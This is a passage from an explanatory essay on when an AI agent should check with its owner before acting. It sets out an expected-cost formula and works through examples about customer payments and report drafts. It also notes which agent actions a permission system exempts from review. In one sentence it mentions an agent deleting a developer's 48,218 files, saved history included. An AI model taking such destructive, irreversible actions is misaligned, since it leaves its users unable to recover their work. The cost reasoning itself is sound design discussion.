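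### What is worth checking

A check is worth having if

p × r × H > K

where p is the chance of an error, r the chance that the check catches it in time, H the harm this avoids, and K the cost of the check, including false alarms. Suppose the owner's sentence has a 2% chance of going wrong, and repairing the payments would take six minutes for each of the 400 customers, or 40 hours in all. The expected loss is 48 minutes of work. A two-minute question that catches half of such errors saves 24 minutes on average, before counting customers who never come back.

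If the agent were drafting a report that the owner would read anyway, and a misreading took ten minutes to fix, the expected loss would be 12 seconds. Asking the same question would then waste the owner's time. Asking at 2 a.m. would be worse still, because the agent would have to either wake the owner or stall the job.

Many actions need no check. Anthropic's system lets an agent read and search files without review, and edit files inside a project, because users can inspect and reverse those edits through the project's saved history. The same reasoning applies to unsent drafts and to analyses run on a copy of the data, as long as a person looks at the result before another system uses it. The exemption for edits works only if the saved history is safe, and the developer who lost 48,218 files kept his history where the agent could delete it.

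The renewal notices don't need a check on what "remove" means either, though the owner might want to read one before going to bed.
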